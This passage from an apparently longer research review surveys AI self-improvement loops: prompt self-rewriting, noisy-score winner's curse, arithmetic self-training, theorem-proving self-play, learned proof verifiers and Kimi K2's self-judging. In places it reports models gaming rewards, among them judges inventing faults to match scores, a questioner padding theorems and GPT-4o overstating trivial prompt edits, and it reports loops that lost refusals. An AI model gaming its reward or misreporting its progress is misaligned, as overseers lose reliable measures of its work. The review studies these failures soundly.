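Models also stopped by themselves more often without a goal (15 of 18 runs) than when asked to improve (7 of 18). Grok-4 finished every run of the first two kinds but none of the third, where a technical limit ended its runs after 18 or 19 rounds. The rates are rough because each condition had only three runs, but the Claude models and GPT-4o clearly differed.

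The models that kept going changed their prompts in different ways. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop. The prompt settled at 200 to 300 words, while about 30% of its distinct words changed each round. In round 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and called the result a remarkable evolution. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. When asked to become happier, Gemini-3 Pro invented a series of characters, each of which found fault with the one before. GPT-5.1 gave itself more and more permissions to feel content, until one prompt reached 2,813 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

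### Stated values

For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in the final prompts of at least five of the nine runs. For GPT-4o, honesty mostly took the form of accuracy and transparency. Helpfulness narrowly missed this five-run threshold. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value.

The wording changed more during the runs than the final prompts show. In 22 of the 54 runs, the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared from the prompt at some point. A Claude model classified the values, and Claude also helped write the paper, so the classification isn't fully independent of the models under study.

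These results cover only the text of the prompts. Stroganov didn't test whether a model whose prompt praises honesty gives more honest answers, or whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Stroganov did ask five of the models about their values directly, and each one's final prompts resembled its own answers more than they resembled the other models' answers. The models apparently wrote down what they already tended to say, and their weights never changed, so it is unsurprising that the values persisted. This is weak evidence about loops that retrain the model, such as those in which Shao's and Liu's models lost refusals.

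### A blind test of the changes

Stroganov tested behaviour only in the runs where models were asked for improvement. Each model answered test questions that the models had written, under both the old and the new prompt. The same model, working under the old prompt, then judged which answer was better. It saw each pair in both orders without being told which prompt had produced which answer, and a preference counted only if it held both times. The test left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available.

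Each cell gives the number of comparisons in which the new prompt did better, did worse, or won no stable preference.

| | First prompt against no prompt | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |
| **All** | 9 / 5 / 2 | 9 / 11 / 40 |

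After the first prompt, changes usually made no clear difference, and were about as likely to make answers worse as better. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 to 2,400 words, and its judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers from the older prompt. Opus did best, but mostly on the first prompt, and it stopped so early that it had only four later comparisons.

The result for GPT-4o is harder to interpret. A judge that picked at random would choose the same answer in both orders about half the time. GPT-4o never did so in 20 comparisons, so it always chose by position. Its answers may have been equally good, or may have differed in ways it couldn't judge. The study had no outside judge to distinguish between these possibilities.

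Stroganov also searched 631 notes in which the models explained their decisions during the improvement runs. None mentions that a difference between two prompts might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check.

### Picking a winner by noisy scores

Chance can make a loop appear to improve steadily even when the scoring is accurate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops that propose several changes, score them on a small test and keep the best one if it beats the current version.

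Suppose that four candidate instructions are equally good and each leads to the right answer 60% of the time. On a test of 16 questions, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{16}} = 0.122$$

or about 12 points. One candidate might get 8 questions right, two might get 10 and the luckiest 12. The loop keeps the last one and records 75%. On average, the highest of four independent scores lies 1.03 standard errors above the true value, which here is 12.6 points. With 256 questions the standard error is 3.1 points and the winner's score is only 3.2 points too high.

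Candidates usually differ in quality, which reduces the error because the winner then owes part of its lead to merit. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and $e$ that of the noise in each score. For $K$ candidates and a fresh set of questions, the best candidate's measured gain exceeds its real gain on average by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If the candidates are equally good, this is $1.03\,e$ for four of them, as in the example. If real differences are as large as the noise, it falls to $0.73\,e$. The noise $e$ includes only what the candidates don't share. When all of them answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score equally and doesn't affect which one wins.

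A loop can make an instruction worse while the measured score rises. A rewrite whose true score is one standard error below the current instruction's still scores higher 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Bad rewrites are common. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

Most loops reuse the same questions in every round, so an instruction that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score and is hard to beat. This may keep bad rewrites from replacing it, but it may also block good ones. Hu and Tang found patterns that fit this explanation but didn't isolate the cause.

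### Sixteen questions or 256

Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses and design of their main experiment in advance. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving math problems (GSM8K). The researchers compared each loop's final score on its own test with its accuracy on 600 other questions.

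The final score was 13 to 20 points above the real accuracy with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. On Banking77, the average reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

A larger test sometimes led to better instructions as well as more accurate scores. On TREC, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. The larger test had no clear benefit on GSM8K, where the loops gained little anyway. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't help over whole runs. Requiring a statistically significant improvement on 16 questions lowered the gains on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because the rule also rejected real improvements.

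Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, showed the same problem. It made real gains of 37 to 39 points on TREC when it started from a one-sentence instruction, and nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from one of the good instructions the model had written. They also tested GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, starting from its best earlier result. The table gives the reported and real gains in points.

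| | 16 questions, reported | 16 questions, real | 256 questions, reported | 256 questions, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The rows for Qwen3.5-4B average four runs each. After seeing these results, the researchers added four more runs, which also showed much less overstatement with 256 questions.

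A small separate test corrects most of the bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used to choose between candidates. This added about a tenth to the resources used by a loop with 16 questions. The test removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and reliably measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

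## Loops that kept improving

Some loops have improved for dozens or hundreds of rounds, by margins far too large to be due to lucky scores. They had help that most of the stalled loops lacked, such as a steady supply of harder problems or a judge that learned from outside evidence.

### One step harder each round

A small language model trained to add short numbers usually fails on much longer ones, but it often correctly adds numbers one digit longer than those it trained on. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this ability in a self-training loop in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Their main model had 14 million weights and no pretraining.

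The researchers first trained the model on millions of easy problems with correct answers. In each later round, a program generated 50,000 slightly harder problems without answers, the model answered them, and the researchers trained it on those answers together with all the earlier data.

| Task | Correct answers supplied for | Filter | Rounds | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | up to 16 digits | none | about 84 | 100 digits |
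| Copying a string of digits | up to 10 digits | none | about 100 | over 120 digits |
| Addition, ordinary order | up to 10 digits | length | 60 | 70 digits |
| Multiplication | up to 5 by 5 digits | length and vote | 31 | 9 by 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | up to 9 steps | vote | about 21 | 30 steps |

Reversed sums start with the units digit, so the model needs only a few digits of input for each digit it writes. In the ordinary order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far right. Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary sums began to fall after a few rounds, and the loop collapsed within ten. The maze loop collapsed too. After seven rounds of multiplication, the unfiltered model solved only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit problems.

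Both filters work without access to the correct answers. The length filter removes short answers, since most wrong answers were too short because the model had dropped digits or skipped steps. For multiplication, it discarded any answer more than ten tokens shorter than the longest in its batch. The other filter is a vote among models trained separately from different random seeds. In multiplication, an answer stayed in the training data only if at least four of five models gave it. On five-by-six-digit problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

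Shafayat's loop also used voting, but it collapsed. All its votes came from one model, so a mistake that model made consistently could win every vote. Separately trained models are less likely to share a mistake. Lee's models also kept training on the original correct answers, which probably made them less likely to give the same answer to everything. But voting can discard a lot of data. If five models are each right 31% of the time, independently of one another, at least four are right on only 3.5% of problems. This loss is acceptable when a program can generate as many problems as the loop needs.

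A program can also check a path through a maze directly. Checking that every move was legal worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. The vote did about as well as checking both.

### How errors build up

Without a filter, wrong answers in one round's data lead to more wrong answers in the next. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. A simple equation shows why filtering matters so much. Let $e_r$ be the share of wrong answers in round $r$, $b$ the share that each increase in difficulty adds, and $g$ the number of new errors that each old one causes:

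$$e_{r+1} = b + g\,e_r$$

If $b$ is 0.1% and $g$ is 1.5, the error rate rises from 0.1% in round one to 11% in round ten and 87% in round fifteen. If a filter removes 90% of the wrong answers before training, $g$ effectively falls to 0.15 and the error rate never exceeds 0.12%.

Real errors build up less regularly. When the researchers added artificial errors to the data for reversed sums, the model tolerated them up to a threshold, after which accuracy on longer sums fell sharply. The threshold was higher in round 20 than in round five. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as a missing digit near the end, did more damage than random numbers. The model also memorized its mistakes, and its accuracy on sums it had once got wrong fell further in later rounds, even as it learned to solve longer sums.

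Progress sped up over the rounds. In copying and reversed addition, the number of extra digits the model could handle grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so later rounds could add more digits at a time. In multiplication, adding more digits at a time let the model master ten-by-ten-digit problems in 19 rounds instead of 41. But for copying and addition, the researchers chose how many digits to add based on accuracy on test problems, which requires the correct answers. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights advanced faster than the small model.

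These tasks suit the method unusually well. A program can generate problems at any chosen difficulty, and the model can usually manage the next step up in difficulty. It can't usually do so for multiplication without written working, where Lee and colleagues consider self-improvement infeasible. Each problem also has only one correct output, so a loss of variety would do little harm. The researchers scored only exact matches and tested neither safety nor whether the Llama models lost other abilities.

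### Proof checkers and new conjectures

In most fields, problems of graded difficulty are harder to generate, and a vote may pick the wrong answer. Formal mathematics has a stronger filter than a vote, because a proof checker such as Lean's rejects any proof with a faulty step, however convincing the proof seems.

The basic loop is expert iteration, which here means rejection sampling in which the model trains only on proofs that a proof checker accepts. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes how the developers of Goedel-Prover trained a sequence of models this way, each on proofs that earlier models had found. Every check adds new information, but the model can imitate only the accepted proofs. When the remaining theorems are too hard, the model finds no new proofs and stops improving.

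In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) tried to get past this point with self-play. Their Self-play Theorem Prover has two roles, a conjecturer that proposes new theorems and a prover that tries to prove them. The conjecturer trains on its earlier conjectures that the prover could barely prove, so its proposals get harder as the prover improves. R-Zero's majority-vote labels became less accurate as its questions got harder, but STP uses a proof checker, which is as reliable on hard theorems as on easy ones.

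A rough calculation shows how practice on easier theorems can help. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem once in 10,000 attempts. With eight attempts per round for 200 rounds, it has a 15% chance of finding a proof. If it learns a technique from related theorems and then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 80%.

STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, while generating 51.3 billion tokens. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.1%. The comparison is between different systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures. STP solved only eight of 644 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition, with 3,200 attempts at each.

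Even with a perfect checker, the conjectures can lose variety. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting statements are diverse, and that the changing data can make training unstable. Existing theory offers limited guidance. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that it mostly covers games between opponents, whereas a prover and a conjecturer cooperate.

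Later systems apply the idea elsewhere. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses it for programs with formal proofs of correctness, because ordinary tests can miss errors that then spread through the loop. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and adding useful theorems to a library for use in later proofs. It has discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some problems written by people. The library keeps every theorem added to it, so the agent can't lose a useful result the way a model can lose a rare method from its weights during training.

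### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

In the theorem-proving loop of Bailey and colleagues, the questioner learned to write padded theorems until a Guide restrained it. The loop ran for 200 rounds. Their model, which has 7 billion weights, overtook STP on the 3,323 target theorems after about a million attempts. After 6.3 million attempts, it had proved more of them than a related model with 671 billion weights could prove in four attempts at each.

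The main measure counts a theorem as solved once the model has ever proved it, so the score can't fall even if the model gets worse. But the share of theorems the model could prove in eight fresh attempts also rose steadily, which rules out a collapse that the main measure would have missed.

To estimate where the run would level off, the researchers fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

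where $R(C)$ is the share of theorems solved after $C$ attempts, $R_0$ the starting share and $A$ the eventual ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of attempts at which half the eventual gain has arrived, and $B$ sets how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling. The projection of 67.1% given earlier is the value of $A$ for the full method, so even this loop was on course to leave about a third of the theorems unproved. Some of them may be impossible, since the researchers relied on GPT-5 mini to remove theorems that were false because of translation errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a lower ceiling, which self-play passed in fewer than 80 rounds.

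Two changes made the loop's gains level off earlier. In one experiment, the researchers stopped training the questioner. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed questioner could write, and the supply of useful ones shrank. In another, they trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares answers within a group much as GRPO does. The solver's entropy collapsed, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The questioner gets no reward for either kind, so it stopped learning, and the solver's ceiling was no higher than with CISPO alone.

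The successful version trained only on theorems that the solver proved in at most half of its attempts. This kept easy theorems from dominating the training data, and the solver's entropy stayed stable. Bailey and colleagues tracked entropy and the form of the generated theorems, but not how many different proofs the solver could find.

They didn't test safety or general abilities either. Earlier training on Lean had already left the model poor at following instructions. When they first asked it to act as the Guide, it used the required format only 54.7% of the time, so they had to fine-tune it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. A model can therefore keep getting better at proofs after losing much of its usefulness for other tasks.

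### A judge that learns from mathematicians

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a model to judge such proofs and improved it along with the model that writes them. They found that models rewarded only for correct final answers often declared flawed proofs valid.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a judge, which the paper calls a verifier, to describe the faults in a proof and predict its score. The judge's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

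This reward did not stop the judge from giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore also had mathematicians rate the judge's critiques, and trained a second judge on those ratings. This meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding had no such outside ratings and soon favoured whichever judgment gave the higher score.

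Training with the meta-verifier raised the average quality rating of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing how accurately the judge predicted scores. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and its ratings were also part of the training reward, so the judge may partly have learned to get high ratings rather than to write better critiques.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. If $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own score and $m$ the quality of its self-assessment, a correctly formatted answer earns

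$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

A writer that calls its own worthless proof perfect earns nothing. One that admits the failure and explains it well earns 0.24, and one that correctly recognizes its proof as perfect earns 1. But if the judge misses a flaw, a writer that also misses it still earns the full reward.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and labelling them took people longer. The researchers replaced this work with extra computation:

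1. The judge analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the analyses are independent, all 16 miss it only 2.8% of the time. Training on the resulting label then teaches the judge to find such flaws in a single analysis. The procedure closely resembles amplification and distillation, except that no person coordinates the copies. It can't help with a kind of flaw the judge never recognizes, because every analysis will miss it.

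In the last two rounds, this procedure supplied all the labels, with no new human scores. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. The new training data consisted of the proofs and the results of checking each one many times with judges trained earlier on human scores.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own judge. The model needed a lot of computation at test time to get these results. It began with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

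These scores cover only the final version, so they show that the method can produce a strong model but not how much each round contributed. The researchers didn't report how varied the model's proofs were or test its safety.

### From checkable tasks to matters of taste

Creative writing and answers to open-ended questions can't simply be marked right or wrong, as proofs can, so the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model to compare its own answers. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot first used existing preference data to teach the model to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, the model compared its answers in pairs under several lists of criteria. Some expressed the company's general values, others aimed to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of request.

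Moonshot kept updating the judge during the run, using the model's latest answers to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. This added new outside evidence throughout training, but from different tasks than those the self-judging was for. The method assumes that a judge that gets better at recognizing correct solutions will also get better at recognizing good writing. Some skills, such as noticing a contradiction, may well carry over, but a correct answer to a mathematics problem provides little evidence about whether a story is moving or merely long.

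The report credits the whole approach with broad improvements but doesn't compare K2 with a version whose judge stayed fixed. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 user votes. That ranking reflects all of its training, so it can't show what the self-critique added.

To guard against narrowing, Moonshot had the model sample more randomly early in training so that it would explore. It also mixed in hand-picked examples to preserve earlier abilities. The report doesn't measure how varied the model's outputs were during training.

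K2's training included safety, unlike the loops where models became less likely to refuse harmful requests. People wrote the initial prompts, one model used them to devise attacks, and another judged whether the attacks succeeded. Moonshot also tested the finished model against attacks and compared it with three other open models. This comparison can't show whether repeated training on K2's own judgments changed its behaviour. Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders know about self-improvement inside leading companies only from what those companies publish, so failed runs may go unreported.

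### Updating or freezing the judge

DeepSeek and Moonshot kept updating their judges, but two papers from October 2026 describe judges that stay fixed while in use. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, tests its judge against counterexamples before using it. It repairs the judge, checks each repair against all earlier cases so that old mistakes don't return, and then freezes it.

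*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) tests how far a frozen judge can replace real experiments. A model with 35 billion weights proposed ideas for machine-learning research, and a judge trained beforehand predicted whether each idea would improve results. The judge made several predictions per idea, and the majority determined the reward. Training helped, most clearly on a graph-generation task, even though nobody ran the proposed experiments during training. More predictions per idea also improved results on two tasks, and the researchers settled on 16. The runs that varied this number lasted only 40 steps, whereas some loops that used majority voting collapsed only after hundreds of updates.

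Freezing the judge keeps it from drifting with the model, but the model may outgrow it. Bailey and colleagues expect this to happen with their Guide. They think the hardest problems will require a Guide that learns which theorems are useful, and they suggest training it on evidence from the loop, by rewarding theorems that soon led the solver to prove the target.
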